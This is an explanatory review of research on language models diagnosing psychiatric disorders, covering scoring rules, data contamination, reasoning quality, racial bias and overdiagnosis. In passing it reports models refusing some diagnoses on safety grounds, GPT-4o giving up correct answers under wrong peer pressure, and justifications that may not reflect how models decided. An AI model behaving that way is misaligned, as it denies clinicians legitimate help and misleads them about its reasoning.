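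A separate task in PsychiatryBench is scored much more strictly. For each of 418 case descriptions, the model must choose the right disorders from a standard list, and it gets no credit if it omits or adds one. GPT-5 chose the exact set in 45% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 33%. When the labels were only broad categories, such as "mood disorders", GPT-5 scored 59% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 55%.

Reasoning did not reliably help on the exact-match task. With reasoning mode on, Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 30% to 33%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 36% to 14%. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) directly studies whether reasoning helps.

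Fong and colleagues used 46 anonymised accounts of real patients diagnosed by psychiatrists at university hospitals, rather than cases from a casebook. Of these accounts, 43 were in Italian. They prepared each case as both a narrative and a bulleted outline, tried three different instructions, and ran every combination three times with GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1. They scored only the model's main diagnosis, giving it 1 point if it matched the reference diagnosis, 0.5 if it was closely related and 0 otherwise.

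GPT-3.5's average scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.88, depending on the format and instruction, and GPT-5.1's ranged from 0.86 to 0.95. The instruction made a small difference for GPT-3.5, which did best when simply asked for a diagnosis and a justification. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1, though the scores were so close to the maximum that a small effect would be hard to see. Both models scored slightly lower on outlines than on narratives under every instruction, but not significantly.

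Because answers could get half credit, an average score doesn't show how often they were exactly right. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.92 on narratives with the simplest instruction, which could mean full credit on 92% of ratings and none on the rest, or full credit on 84% and half credit on the other 16%.

The newest models in these studies came out in late 2025, about a year ago. Models released since then probably do at least as well on tests like Fong's, but those tests leave little room for improvement, so the harder scoring methods are now more informative.

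### Why the scores vary so much

Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, tried to combine the results of studies that used models to detect depression, anxiety, PTSD or suicide risk. GPT-4's pooled sensitivity was 83%, but the prediction interval, the range where a new study's result would likely fall, was 2% to 100%, so the pooled figure barely helps predict that result.

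Differences in scoring are one of the main reasons accuracy varies on teaching cases. Suppose a patient's main diagnosis is major depressive disorder, with comorbid alcohol use disorder. A model lists, in order, persistent depressive disorder, major depressive disorder, alcohol use disorder and generalised anxiety disorder. Depending on the scoring method, this answer could be marked completely right or completely wrong.

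| Rule | Study that used it | Verdict on this answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer must contain "depress" | Levkovich | Correct |
| The main diagnosis must be in the first five | Wang and Jiang | Correct |
| The model's main diagnosis earns full, half or no credit | Fong and colleagues | Probably half credit |
| The first diagnosis must match | Wang and Jiang | Wrong |
| The whole set must match | Fouda and colleagues | Wrong |

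Keyword matching is usually lenient. Levkovich counted any answer containing "post" or "trauma" as correct for PTSD, and any answer containing "social" as correct for social phobia. But keyword matching can be too strict. For schizophrenia, the answer had to contain "schizophrenia" or "psychosis", and neither string appears in "schizophreniform disorder" or "psychotic disorder". Levkovich also checked answers by hand, so it is unclear whether the strict keywords explain any of ChatGPT-4's low score on early schizophrenia.

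Asking for several diagnoses makes an exact match much harder. If a patient has two disorders, and a model has an 80% chance of finding each one and an 80% chance of not adding a third, it will get the exact set in 51% of such cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), assuming these events are independent. GPT-5's 45% on PsychiatryBench is therefore compatible with fairly good performance on each disorder separately, but it is still a poor result for anyone who plans to copy the model's list into a patient's record.

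Giving a model a list of options raises its score in two ways. The simpler one is that the model can guess correctly. A model that knows the answer to 80% of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest will score 85% on average.

Multiple-choice options can also remove the difficult part of the diagnosis. One of the questions that Wang and Jiang used describes a woman who has not slept for days, talks rapidly, hears a voice and believes she is married to the twin brother of the American president. She says she uses only "natural substances" and refuses blood and urine tests. The intended answer is bipolar disorder. The other options include schizophrenia and delusional disorder but not drug-induced psychosis, so a student choosing from the list never has to consider drugs. A model answering without the list might reasonably put drug-induced psychosis first, and the scorer would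 mark that as a mistake.

### A good final diagnosis can follow a poor differential

A differential diagnosis is the set of disorders that could explain a patient's symptoms, and clinicians need it to decide what to ask or test next. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested this stage separately from the final diagnosis. The study gave 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The cases were from general medicine, not psychiatry.

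Each model received a case in stages, as a doctor might. It first read the history, examination and test results, then answered questions on the differential diagnosis, further tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. At each stage it had to select every correct option and no incorrect ones. Models often failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions, but the failure rate for the final diagnosis was below 40%, according to HealthDay (2026), a medical news service.

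Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer, while doctors keep several possibilities open. The failure rates alone do not show this, because a model fails a question whether it selects one disorder too many or only one of several correct ones. All-or-nothing scoring also makes long lists hard to get right. If a question has ten options and a model judges each one independently with 85% accuracy, it will get the whole question right only about 20% of the time.

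A second analysis in the same study suggests a smaller gap, with accuracy about 21 percentage points lower for differential diagnosis than for final diagnosis. Average accuracy over all the stages was between 81% and 90% on this measure, which is hard to reconcile with the failure rates unless it gave partial credit. The models were still weaker at differential diagnosis, but their lists were probably often nearly right.

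Wang and Jiang's results seem to show the opposite, since GPT-4o always listed the correct diagnosis but often failed to rank it first. But the two tests were scored differently. GPT-4o listed ten disorders with no penalty for unlikely ones, while Rao's models lost all credit for one wrong inclusion. Both results are consistent with a model that can name the right disorder but is poor at judging which others deserve serious consideration.

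That weakness would matter in psychiatry, where the exclusion rules depend on considering the alternatives. A model could correctly name depression in most patients with low mood and still be unsafe if it did not prompt anyone to ask about steroids or past mania. We can't tell from Rao's study how often this happens, because it did not test psychiatric cases. It also left the models' optional reasoning settings off and had no doctors for comparison, so we don't know how many doctors would have ticked exactly the right boxes.

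### Could the models have seen the answers?

Testing a model on published cases is risky because it may have learned the answers in training, a problem called data contamination. Popular textbooks and examination questions are likely to be in the training data. *100 Cases in Psychiatry*, the book that D'Souza and colleagues used, is also one of the sources for PsychiatryBench. Fouda and colleagues acknowledge that their textbooks are probably in the training data of many of the models they tested. Wang and Jiang raise the same problem about their examination questions. Some of these questions must be old, because one sample question offers "ego-dystonic homosexuality" as an option, a diagnosis that the American Psychiatric Association removed from the DSM in 1987.

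How much could contamination inflate a score? Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the cases and always gets those right, and that its accuracy on unfamiliar cases is *a*. Then:

observed score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*

If a model scores 90% after memorising half the cases, and it gets all of those right, its accuracy on the rest is 80%. For its accuracy on the rest to be only 60%, it would have to have memorised three quarters of the cases. That is possible for a famous casebook, but the contamination would have to be very thorough.

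Fouda and colleagues reply that their tasks require models to apply knowledge rather than recite it. This isn't very convincing, because the book prints the case and the answer together, so a model that recognises the case can give the answer without applying any knowledge.

Results on less familiar cases are better evidence against memorisation. Fong's cases came from hospital patients and were mostly in Italian, so they are much less likely than a bestselling casebook to be in the training data, although earlier studies had used them. GPT-3.5 still averaged at least 0.73 on them and GPT-5.1 at least 0.86. GPT-4o also failed to put the right answer first on two thirds of Wang and Jiang's questions, which fits poorly with memorisation. Contamination has probably raised some of the scores on published cases, but it is unlikely to explain most of the models' success.

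A cleaner test would use unpublished cases that clinicians wrote after the model's training ended. Fouda and colleagues recommend such tests for future versions of PsychiatryBench.

### The author has already chosen the facts

Researchers can fix contamination by using new cases, but selection is harder to fix because choosing details to fit the diagnosis is part of writing a vignette. The examination questions that Wang and Jiang used are at most 200 words long. Fouda and colleagues acknowledge that textbook cases are tidier than clinical notes and contain too many rare and classic presentations. They also note that PsychiatryBench has few emergencies, such as acute mania or imminent suicide risk.

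Diagnosing from a vignette is still difficult. Psychiatrists who read the same selected facts often disagree with the intended answer, as leading psychiatrists did in Urkin's study and doctors did in Boberg's. If a model does as well as doctors on the same text, that is evidence of skill in interpreting a written case. Some real situations also resemble the test, such as when a clinician has finished an assessment and wants a second opinion on the write-up.

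The defence fails if the model has to find the facts itself. *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates psychiatric encounters, including the interview, clinical notes, diagnosis and treatment, and compares models' results with references from patients' health records. The strongest model scored 37 percentage points below clinicians on the objective measures, and a major weakness was the mental status examination. The gap covers more than diagnosis, so we can't subtract it from a vignette score. But in a vignette, someone else has already done the mental status examination and recorded the relevant findings.

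## Does the model's diagnosis follow from the symptoms?

A correct diagnosis does not show how the model reached it. Many accounts of depression read alike, so a model could learn that an exhausted, sleepless, hopeless patient usually gets the label "major depressive disorder" and be right most of the time without applying any criteria. We can tell whether a model is applying the criteria only in cases where they lead to a different diagnosis than resemblance to typical cases would, as with the teacher whose symptoms began after she started steroids.

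A diagnosis that follows from the symptoms should change when a fact relevant to the diagnostic criteria changes, and not otherwise. Few studies test this directly. Some studies have psychiatrists read the reasoning that models write, some look at which details tend to go with a diagnosis, and some change a detail that should make no difference.

### What psychiatrists found in the models' reasoning

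*MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 712 anonymised hospital records. Two senior psychiatrists labelled each record under ICD-11, with a kappa above 0.8. The researchers left out patients with more than one disorder. Each model had to choose one of 16 broad categories, such as mood disorders, and one of 76 specific disorders.

The models chose the right category much more often than the right disorder. GPT-5.1 got the category right for 81% of records and the disorder right for 54%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81% and 60%. One would expect this gap if the models matched descriptions, because the general picture is often enough to recognise a mood disorder, while the specific diagnosis depends on details such as the number of past episodes. But one would also expect it of any diagnostician, since choosing among 76 disorders is harder than choosing among 16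 categories.

To find out what went wrong, Sun and colleagues sampled 20 wrong answers from each model, 360 in all, and had 12 psychiatrists classify 30 each.

| Error | What the psychiatrist saw | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference | The model identified the symptoms but drew the wrong conclusion | 25% |
| Identification failure | The model listed possible diagnoses but did not identify the right one | 22% |
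| Symptom omission | The model left out important symptoms | 21% |
| Typing error | The answer did not match the name of any listed disorder | 7% |
| Refusal | The model declined to answer, often citing safety | 4% |
| Other | Includes answers with no reasoning and answers with no main diagnosis | 21% |

About two thirds of the errors were therefore failures to use the evidence properly, and few were superficial. Sun and colleagues conclude that models link symptom keywords directly to disease labels, whereas psychiatrists form hypotheses and rule them out.

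The error analysis doesn't establish that. The psychiatrists read only wrong answers, so we don't know how often the reasoning behind correct answers was just as poor. Nobody classified psychiatrists' own mistakes for comparison. Each model contributed 20 errors regardless of its accuracy, so ClinicalGPT-R1, which got 11% of the disorders right, counts as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The shares of each error type therefore describe a mixture of weak and strong models rather than the best ones.

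One of the published examples also shows that it can be hard to tell which diagnosis follows from a record. A 39-year-old woman has had low mood and poor sleep for six days, and this is her fourth admission. The reference diagnosis is recurrent depressive disorder. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model, answered bipolar II disorder after speculating that she might have had hypomania in the past. This is clearly bad reasoning, because the record does not mention hypomania. GPT-OSS-120B answered a single depressive episode, and Sun and colleagues fault it for ignoring her earlier admissions for depression. But the record doesn't give the reason for those admissions, and her six days of symptoms are short of the two weeks that ICD-11 requires for a depressive episode. The reference diagnosis is probably right, but it seems to rest on something the doctors knew and did not write down.

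### Training a model to reason like a psychiatrist

Sun and colleagues then trained their own models to reason in steps. The larger one, MentalSeek-Dx-14B, started from Qwen2.5-14B, a small general model that got 30% of the disorders right. After training, it got 70%, ten percentage points more than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers also trained versions without some of the steps, which helps explain the gain. Training on about 14,000 cases without the structured reasoning raised the score from 30% to 47%. Adding the reasoning raised it to 64%. In that reasoning, the model sorts the symptoms into a category, lists candidate disorders and compares them against the criteria. The last six points came from reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well.

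So worked reasoning accounts for 17 of the 40 points. This is good evidence that practice in going through the criteria improves diagnosis, but weaker evidence that the model reasons the way it appears to. The reinforcement stage rewarded the model for the right category, for placing the right disorder near the top of the candidate list, and for the right final answer, but not for a sound argument connecting them. Twelve medical experts who did not know which model had written what rated MentalSeek-Dx's reasoning above that of three other models, so its text at least reads more like a psychiatrist's.

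Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, prepared the training cases for MentalSeek-Dx. It chose a diagnosis for each case and then rewrote the case to fit, removing unrelated symptoms and inventing any core ones that were missing. MentalSeek-Dx did much better on the benchmark than DeepSeek-R1, which got only 55% right. This is probably because, even when DeepSeek-R1 chose the wrong diagnosis, the rewritten case would still be a correct example of that diagnosis. But a model trained on such cases gets no practice with symptoms that don't fit the diagnosis.

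### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Psychiatrists can judge only what a model writes, and its written reasoning may not be the process that produced the diagnosis. Reasoning written before the diagnosis can influence it, because the model generates each word from all the words so far, but the model might have given the same diagnosis whatever the reasoning said. An explanation written after the diagnosis cannot have influenced it.

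In *Patterns vs. Patients*, a Polish-language experiment, Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025) had 16 models and model variants diagnose people from their life stories and then justify the diagnoses. Llama 3.3 70B tied for third place on diagnosis even though its justifications contained faulty grammar, nonexistent words and stray fragments of text, so its diagnoses did not come from those justifications. A model could also reach a diagnosis by pattern matching and then give a fluent, clinically sensible justification for it.

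A better test would be to alter a model's reasoning partway through and see whether the diagnosis changes. None of these studies did that.

### Which evidence moves the answer?

Another approach is to look at which details go with a positive diagnosis. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) used interviews in which 555 American adults talked about stressful events, how they coped and who supported them. The interviewers did not ask about psychiatric symptoms. Five models read each transcript and answered yes or no for one condition at a time. Clinicians separately gave the same people a structured diagnostic interview, which supplied the reference diagnoses.

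The models' accuracy looks respectable until one compares it with the accuracy of giving everyone the same answer.

| Condition | Share of participants who had it | Accuracy of the same answer for everyone | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 27% | 73% ("no") | 72% | 68% |
| Depression | 15% | 85% ("no") | 86% | 85% |
| PTSD | 23% | 77% ("no") | 81% | 79% |
| Any current disorder | 52% | 52% ("yes") | 57% | 65% |

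The models extracted some information from the transcripts. Across models and conditions, the Matthews correlation coefficient ranged from 0.16 to 0.38, where 0 means the answers are unrelated to the reference and 1 means they are perfect. But transcripts that don't cover symptoms provide little basis for a diagnosis, so the models had to rely a good deal on indirect signs.

GPT-4.1 Mini wrote two or three sentences of explanation before each answer. To see which signs mattered, Zhu and colleagues counted the words in these explanations that referred to symptoms, to impairment (such as being unable to work) and to protective context (such as coping strategies or a supportive family). Impairment words were associated with a "yes" for anxiety, depression and PTSD, and protective words with a "no" for every condition. When the model missed an anxiety disorder, its explanation contained 1.28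 protective words on average, compared with 0.74 when it correctly said yes. When it missed depression, its explanation contained 0.16 impairment words on average, compared with 0.57 when it correctly said yes.

Impairment is relevant because it can satisfy criterion B for a depressive episode, but distress alone also satisfies it. No criterion rules out depression in someone who has a loving family and goes to work every day, so a model that rejects the diagnosis for those reasons is not applying the criteria.

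The model may still be making a sensible guess. Clinicians were less likely to diagnose a disorder in people whose explanations contained protective words, so with little else to go on, counting a supportive family against the diagnosis would improve accuracy on average. The people missed this way would tend to be those who are ill but coping.

Zhu and colleagues also make a claim that I think is much shakier, that the model often recognised symptoms and then discounted them. For PTSD, the explanations contained more symptom words when the model wrongly answered no (6.34) than when it rightly answered yes (4.67). But a word count also includes symptoms that the model describes as absent. In a sample explanation they print, the model found "no clear reports of persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness" and answered no. Three of those terms are on the list of symptom words. If explanations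 for "no" tend to list symptoms the person does not have, the count will be high for that reason alone.

The same problem should not undermine the finding on impairment. If the model also wrote "no impairment" when it said no, the measured connection between impairment words and "yes" may understate the real one. Still, these are all correlations within text that the model wrote, and Zhu and colleagues say that such text may not reflect how the model decided. A researcher would have to add a supportive family to a transcript and run the model again to show that this changes the answer.

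### Borderline and narcissistic personality disorder

Drożdż and colleagues compared models with professionals on interview transcripts, which are much closer to what a patient would say. In interviews of 50 to 70 minutes, people told their life stories. Three people had borderline personality disorder (unstable emotions, relationships and self-image), three had narcissistic personality disorder (grandiosity, a need for admiration and a lack of empathy), and one was healthy. Three psychiatrists and three psychotherapists read the same seven transcripts, which took them about five hours each. Each model diagnosed every case three times, without a list of options.

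Twelve of the 16 models and variants got 12 of their 21 diagnoses right. A model would get that score if it recognised every borderline case (nine diagnoses) and the healthy person (three) but missed every narcissistic case, and the overall results suggest that most models did roughly that. The models recognised 98% of the borderline cases and 3.5% of the narcissistic ones, compared with 67% and 33% for the professionals. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro ever diagnosed narcissistic personality disorder correctly, and in only one of the three people who had it.

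The models' success with borderline cases is less impressive because they also gave the diagnosis to people who did not have it. They were right in 73% of their borderline diagnoses, while professionals were right in all of theirs. The models also diagnosed avoidant personality disorder 54 times in 336 attempts, although nobody in the sample had it.

The models identified the narcissistic patients as ill, and rated the severity of their disorders correctly 41% of the time, compared with 22% for the professionals. So the problem lay at least partly in choosing the label. Drożdż and colleagues suggest that models are reluctant to call someone a narcissist because developers train them to be agreeable. The much larger research literature on borderline personality disorder could also have made that label the default. The study can't separate these explanations. Asking the models about each narcissistic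 trait without mentioning narcissism would be one way to do so, because it would show whether they recognise the traits but withhold the label.

Either way, the label seems to have depended on more than the patient's account. But the sample was very small, at seven transcripts. Gemini 3 Pro gave 15 correct answers and the typical model gave 12, a difference that amounts to a single patient whom Gemini diagnosed correctly three times. The professionals' diagnoses are not a firm standard either, because agreement among them was low (kappa = 0.11).

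The two groups also explained their diagnoses differently. Professionals wrote briefly, referred to the patient's sense of self and experience of time, and sometimes said that the text was insufficient. Models wrote at length about "patterns" and used words like "chronic" and "rigid". They never chose the lowest confidence rating, "guessing", which the professionals used for 19% of their diagnoses. These differences suggest that models may reach a diagnosis differently from professionals, but they may only reflect how the two groups write about one.

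### Asking the same question ten times

A model should give the same diagnosis each time it is run on the same text, because nothing about the patient has changed. ChatGPT-4's diagnosis of Levkovich's early schizophrenia vignette changed between runs.

In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025) tested repeatability by asking each model the same 150 multiple-choice questions ten times. The questions came from a preparation book for the American psychiatry board examination and covered general psychiatric knowledge, such as drug treatment, as well as diagnosis. On the first attempt, GPT-3.5 got 58% right, GPT-4 84% and GPT-4o 87%.

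GPT-4 got 126 questions right and 24 wrong. It gave the same answer all ten times on 90% of the questions it got right (about 113) and 25% of those it got wrong (six). A unanimous answer was therefore right about 95% of the time. When its answers varied, the first one was right only about 42% of the time (13 of 31).

This makes repeating a question an easy and useful check, and a much better one than asking the model how sure it is. Before each question, Hanss and colleagues asked the models to rate their chance of answering well from 1 to 100. Neither model's ratings were related to its accuracy. GPT-4o's rating was above 70 for every question, including those it got wrong, and GPT-4's was below 20 for most of the questions it got right.

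A model's diagnosis may not follow from the symptoms even if it gives the same answer every time, though a changing answer is a sign that the text did not settle the diagnosis for the model. A model that always matches a description to the same wrong label will be consistent, as with the six questions that GPT-4 got wrong ten times out of ten. The models also saw their earlier answers when they answered again, which may have made them more or less consistent than they would have been in separate conversations.

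Researchers have found that changing the wording has little effect in fairly clear cases, such as Fong's narratives and outlines. A larger experiment, which also varied the patient's race, found almost no difference between clear vignettes written in colloquial, clinical and person-centred language.

### Changing the patient's race

That experiment is the most informative test of whether models respond to details that should not affect the diagnosis. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 short vignettes. Each opened with the patient's sex, race or ethnicity, age, income, command of English and place of residence, followed by a clinical description. Half of the vignettes clearly described anorexia nervosa, and the other half were ambiguous. In one ambiguous vignette, the patient has lost weight and appetite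 after a stressful event, seems withdrawn, and denies being preoccupied with food. Ten models from five developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, each gave one diagnosis per vignette.

For the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost 100% of the time, regardless of the patient or the vignette's style. For the ambiguous cases, the diagnosis varied greatly with the patient's race and ethnicity.

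| Patient described as | Anorexia nervosa | Major depressive disorder |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25% | 25% |
| Black | 16% | 62% |
| Latine (Latino or Latina) | 7% | 71% |
| Asian | 46% | about 15% (worked out from the overall rate) |

All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White ones. Patients with low incomes were less likely to get a diagnosis of anorexia (20%) than those with high incomes (27%).

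When symptoms are unclear, a good diagnostician considers how common a disorder is in the patient's group, but this doesn't explain the models' results for sex. They diagnosed anorexia in 30% of the men and 18% of the women, though it is much more common in women.

The differences are this large partly because the models could give only one diagnosis, with no explanation. A slight preference for depression over anorexia would therefore count as a complete change of diagnosis, while a clinician who received both as possibilities might hardly notice the difference.

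Some of the results are also strange enough to need checking. In 720 attempts, no model diagnosed depression in any White woman, although the rates above imply that about half of the White men got that diagnosis. McCalla and colleagues state that matched vignettes had identical clinical text, word for word, and they published all the vignettes. I would want someone to confirm that the ambiguous text was the same for every group before relying on the exact figures.

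Earlier evidence is more mixed. Bouguettaya and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, gave four models three versions of ten psychiatric cases: one that did not indicate the patient's race, one that implied it, and one that stated the patient was African American. A neuropsychologist and a social psychologist rated the answers for bias from 0 to 3. According to MD Psych Foundation's *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*, most diagnoses scored 1.5 or less, and the larger problem was that models proposed worse treatment when the text indicated race. Lutton (2025), in *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows*, reports that the bias was greatest in the schizophrenia cases. The study can reveal bias, but ten cases and two raters are too few to measure it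 precisely.

In general medicine, Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds. The background sometimes changed the models' recommendations, including whether the patient should have a mental health evaluation. But the systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* also covers studies that found no racial bias, including one that tested GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy.

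McCalla's clear and ambiguous vignettes suggest one reason for the disagreement. If race affects the diagnosis mainly when the symptoms leave room for it, studies that use textbook cases will tend to find less bias than studies that use ambiguous cases, which are more like real patients.

### Pressure from colleagues who are wrong

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after several others, secretly working for him, had given the same wrong answer. Many went along with the group. *The power of social influence*, a recent replication, found that people gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, and 25% when they were paid for being right.

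*A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment* (2025) describes a version of this experiment with GPT-4o. The model answered with a single letter on tasks that ranged from choosing which circle resembled a target to a psychiatric assessment. It got all 30 answers right with no pressure and 30% right under full pressure from peers who gave the wrong answer in the prompt. Its score under partial pressure fell in between.

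The 30% is for all the tasks together, so we can't infer from it how often GPT-4o would abandon a psychiatric diagnosis. There were only 30 answers per condition, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may abandon their answers more or less often.

A colleague's opinion can also be a good reason for a model to change its diagnosis. Suppose a model is 90% confident in one of two diagnoses, and a colleague who is right 85% of the time prefers the other. The odds in favour of the model's diagnosis fall from 9 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, so it should still slightly prefer its own answer. If a second, independent colleague of equal skill agrees with the first, the model's diagnosis has only a 22% chance of being right, and the model should switch. Some deference is therefore reasonable in an uncertain psychiatric case, but not when the model is comparing circles that it can judge for itself.

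A psychiatrist who wants a second opinion needs an independent one, and a model that tends to agree with whatever diagnosis appears in the prompt will confirm the psychiatrist's mistakes too. Until someone shows that current models don't do this, a psychiatrist who consults one should describe the patient and leave out the suspected diagnosis.

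## Why do models give too many diagnoses, and do explicit rules help?

A model that finds the right disorder can still mislead a patient by adding several wrong ones. In *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o directly for the diagnoses in each vignette from a casebook, *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases*. GPT-4o did best, with a sensitivity of 76.7% and a positive predictive value of 40.4%. So for every 100 reference diagnoses, it gave roughly 77 correct diagnoses and 113 wrong ones.

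Pendse and colleagues also found that GPT-4o gave extra diagnoses when they tested it on 97 DSM-5 training cases. It gave at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases, but in 70.3% it also gave a diagnosis that was not in the reference. When they changed the patients' names, pronouns and descriptions but kept the symptoms the same, some diagnoses, such as cultural bereavement, appeared only in patients of colour. At least some of the extra diagnoses therefore came from something other than the symptoms.

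### How a decision tree works

Sarma and colleagues tried to reduce overdiagnosis with decision trees, in which each answer leads to another question or to a diagnosis. They took the trees from the *DSM-5-TR Handbook of Differential Diagnosis*, a guide for clinicians from American Psychiatric Association Publishing that contains thirty of them. Each tree starts from a symptom, such as depressed mood, and the clinician considers whether a substance or medical condition is causing it before choosing among the primary disorders.

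The following is a much simplified tree for depressed mood, based on the DSM criteria.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did a drug or medication cause the low mood? | Substance- or medication-induced depressive disorder | Go to 2 |
| 2. Did another medical condition cause it? | Depressive disorder due to another medical condition | Go to 3 |
| 3. Has the patient had five of the nine symptoms in the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest, with distress or impairment? | Go to 4 | Consider a milder depressive disorder, adjustment disorder (an excessive reaction to a stressful event) or no disorder |
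| 4. Has the patient had delusions or hallucinations for at least two weeks outside any mood episode? | Go to the tree for psychosis | Go to 5 |
| 5. Has the patient ever had a manic episode? | Bipolar I disorder | Go to 6 |
| 6. Has the patient ever had a hypomanic episode? | Bipolar II disorder | Major depressive disorder |

The teacher in the earlier example has felt empty for three weeks, sleeps four hours a night and has stopped going to work. If nothing else is relevant, the answers are no, no, yes, no, no and no, and she has major depressive disorder. If her symptoms began a few days after she started a high dose of steroids, the answer to question 1 is probably yes and the tree ends there. If instead, two years ago, she spent ten days hardly sleeping and emptied her savings account, she reaches question 5 and probably has bipolar I disorder.

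If she has believed for two years that her neighbours broadcast her thoughts, question 4 leads to the tree for psychosis. Schizophrenia requires at least two of five kinds of psychotic symptom, according to Empendium's *Key elements of the DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for common psychotic disorders*. If this delusion is her only psychotic symptom, delusional disorder is more likely, even though she has been ill for much longer than the six months schizophrenia requires.

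A model that answers directly could list major depressive disorder, insomnia disorder and generalised anxiety disorder for any of these versions of the teacher, since she is low, sleepless and presumably worried. The tree gives a shorter list because each route through it ends in one diagnosis. If she also had panic attacks, a clinician would have to start a second tree from that symptom to reach a second diagnosis.

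### What the trees changed

Sarma and colleagues converted the handbook's trees into yes-or-no questions, had the model answer them from the vignette, and used each answer to choose the next question. They set aside some of their 93 vignettes for refining the questions (Dolan, 2026, *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*). At first, the models misread some terms. For example, they confused substance use with the side effects of medical treatment, and they misinterpreted "ego-dystonic", which describes thoughts that a person experiences as unwanted and alien. The first mistake would matter for the teacher on steroids, because a model that takes "substance" to mean alcohol and street drugs would answer no to question 1 and go on to diagnose major depressive disorder.

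With the refined trees, GPT-4o's PPV rose from 40.4% to 65.3% and its sensitivity fell from 76.7% to 70.9%. For every 100 reference diagnoses, it gave about 71 correct diagnoses and 38 wrong ones, or six fewer correct and 75 fewer wrong than before. GPT-4o's drop in sensitivity was not statistically significant, but sensitivity fell significantly in four of the study's six experiments, so the trees seem to make models miss some disorders.

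The trees probably helped partly because the handbook and the casebook both follow DSM-5-TR, so a model that follows the handbook should agree more with the casebook. That agreement is what a clinician who wants a DSM diagnosis needs, but it does not show that the shorter lists are better for patients.

A model could also do better with a tree only because it has the criteria. *WiseMind* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4o interview simulated patients with depressive, bipolar or anxiety disorders. GPT-4o reached the right diagnosis 32% of the time without the criteria, 36% with the criteria as plain text, and 38% with only the passages relevant to the patient's last answer. Accuracy rose to 71% when the same criteria were arranged as a tree. The text seems to have helped little because the model still had to decide which rule to apply and when.

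However, this comparison favours the tree. Another language model played the patients. Wu and colleagues generated each patient's story from a path through the same tree, so an interviewer who follows the tree asks about exactly the facts in the story. Each patient also had only one target diagnosis, so the study does not show how using a tree affects the diagnosis of someone with two disorders.

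### Asking the model to check its own list

A simpler method is to let the model list its diagnoses and then ask it whether they are all necessary. In June 2026 Sarma and colleagues published a test of this method, which they call self-verification, on 106 vignettes from the same casebook, with 163 reference diagnoses in total. They tested two ordinary models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off, and two reasoning models, o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

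Each model first listed DSM-5-TR diagnoses. For self-verification, it then compared them two at a time and judged whether both were necessary or whether "one of these two diagnoses is better explained by the other". If the model kept only one, the other was permanently removed. The process stopped when the model had kept both diagnoses in every remaining pair or only one diagnosis was left, so self-verification could shorten a list but never add to it or empty it.

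Suppose the list for the teacher is major depressive disorder, adjustment disorder and insomnia disorder. The first question pairs major depressive disorder with adjustment disorder, and the model keeps only major depressive disorder. The second pairs it with insomnia disorder. If the model's answer is that depression explains the insomnia, only major depressive disorder remains.

The table shows what happened, using the study's counts over all 106 vignettes.

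| Model | Diagnoses in first list | Correct | Wrong | Correct diagnoses removed | Wrong diagnoses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 257 | 124 | 133 | 3 | 54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 233 | 125 | 108 | 5 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 213 | 127 | 86 | 6 | 19 |
| o3-pro | 183 | 135 | 48 | 9 | 8 |

Self-verification worked well for Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing 57 diagnoses, of which only three were correct. For o3-pro, it removed nine correct diagnoses and eight wrong ones. That is still better than deleting diagnoses at random, since only about a quarter of o3-pro's diagnoses were wrong, but it is hard to recommend a check that removes more correct diagnoses than wrong ones.

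The check probably did less for o3-pro because its first lists were already short, averaging 1.73 diagnoses per vignette, compared with 2.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.54 in the reference. The pairs that remained on its lists were presumably harder to judge. If so, the check may do even less for current models, which are stronger than o3-pro. However, neither of Sarma's studies includes a model released in 2026.

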